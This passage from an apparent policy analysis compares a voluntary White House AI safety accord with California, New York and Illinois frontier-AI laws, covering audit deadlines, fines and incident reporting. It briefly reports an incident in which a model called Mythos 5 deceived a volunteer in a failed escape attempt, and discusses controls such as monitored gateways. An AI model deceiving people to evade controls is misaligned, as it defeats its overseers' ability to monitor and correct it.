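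The administration has since set deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to apply. That matters little if they spend January learning how each laboratory works, but a company could also use the month to negotiate a lenient audit scope.

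The accord sets no penalty for missing either date. Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as the formal adoption of industry self-regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

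The accord might gain force in two ways. It mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, though without naming members. A board without legal powers could do little more than make requests. The companies may face a more immediate risk from their own publicity. A company that told customers it had an independent auditor when it had none could face an ordinary claim for deception, much as MORSECORP did over its security score.

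Britain has not gone further so far. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI proposes to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, and says it isn't seeking to mandate requirements.

### Three state laws with penalties

Binding rules for frontier developers in the United States come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury,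 they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers, describes the same revenue threshold and a similar duty to publish a safety framework, but a deadline of only 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer just above the threshold, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% or more under the EU's AI Act, so bad publicity would probably worry the company more.

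Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audits resemble the third layer of the White House Accord, except that developers can't opt out of them.

California's reporting duty, at least, has a narrow trigger and may not cover the summer's escapes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage through a single incident. An incident is reportable if such a risk materialises, or if loss of control of a model or theft of its weights causes death or injury. It is also reportable if a model deceives its own developer to evade controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed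 to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 deceived a volunteer rather than its developer, its attempt failed and nobody was injured. The incident would therefore probably not be reportable under SB 53 even if it had happened at Anthropic. The voluntary October practices do cover it, as well as near-misses.

These laws apply even less to the invoice theft, because the company isn't a frontier developer and the $8,400 loss is far below the $1 billion threshold.

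None of the three laws requires developers to use an allowlist, single-use machines or an automatic stop. California, for example, requires developers to describe in a framework how they protect the weights of unreleased models, but lets them choose the method. This avoids the rigid mandates that TechNet feared, but it also lets a developer obey the law by publishing an accurate description of weak controls.

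The October practices could become binding under SB 53 if developers write them into their frameworks. A framework must explain how the developer takes account of national standards and industry best practice, and a developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the law. A developer that wrote "all agent traffic passes through a monitored gateway" into its framework could be fined for letting a test run without one. Its lawyers may therefore prefer vaguer wording, such as "appropriate network controls". The Illinois audits could discourage such wording if auditors have to judge whether the controls are adequate. If auditors only compare a developer's conduct with its published framework, vague wording will make the audit easier to pass.
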